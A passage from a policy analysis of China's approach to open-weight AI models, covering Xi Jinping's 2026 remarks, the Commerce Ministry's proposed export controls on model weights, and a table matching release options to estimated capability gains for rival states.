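The Chinese government has to weigh the same advantages and risks. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) points out that the official plans of both the United States and China call for open models. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about the pace of AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

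Openness has served China well. USCC describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to wider use. Chinese officials also want to help developing countries build up their AI, and one Chinese academic has described open models as a "digital public good" that Beijing can offer them on certain conditions, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

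But nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as a ban on publishing those models (CNAS, 2026).

On October 16, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, so the parameter limit matters more for now. Kimi K3 and three other models exceed it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a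 narrower rule, which would cover only large models trained on "important data" that could endanger national security if it leaked.

The ministry's reasons resemble those given in Washington. It warned that such technology could help attackers get into critical infrastructure and defence systems, and could threaten national security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. It also promised automatic licences for open-source development and exempted anything already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule takes effect.

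It's unclear whether this will stop Chinese companies from releasing open models. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and ChinaTalk thinks one question on the form may be aimed at open releases. The government could approve every release automatically or use the system to block one. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

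Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, urges some caution about predictions of a crackdown, because observers have expected one since January 2025 and the releases have continued. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models, partly for commercial reasons. Some Chinese laboratories already keep their newest weights private, and they may not be able to afford to train increasingly expensive models and give them away.

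Whether China keeps publishing open models also affects American decisions. If it stopped, and the gaps Raschka measured in December persisted, a small state would wait about six months for an equally good open model instead of three. An American release at launch would then save that state twice as much time, and would also be worth more to allies and small firms.

### Which option fits which estimate

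The best fit depends on who would gain time, how much, and whether anyone could use the delay.

| Estimated speed-up | Option that fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero for every acquirer of concern | Publish at launch | No way back if the estimate is wrong |
| A few months, but nobody would use the delay | Publish at launch or after a short wait | Hostile states gain those months |
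| A few months, and defenders could finish important work | Give vetted defenders access, then publish | Other users go without at first |
| Months for China, years for small states | Sell access, and publish once an equally good open model exists | Allies and small firms may wait years for weights |
| Years for every acquirer of concern | Keep the model in-house with strong security, possibly with legal limits on publication | Few people control the model or can examine it |

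A developer that is unsure which row applies can start with a more restrictive option and relax it later, but it can't undo a release.

This favours waiting, but less strongly if customers build their products on a Chinese model in the meantime. The developer can still publish the weights later, but those customers may not want to switch again.
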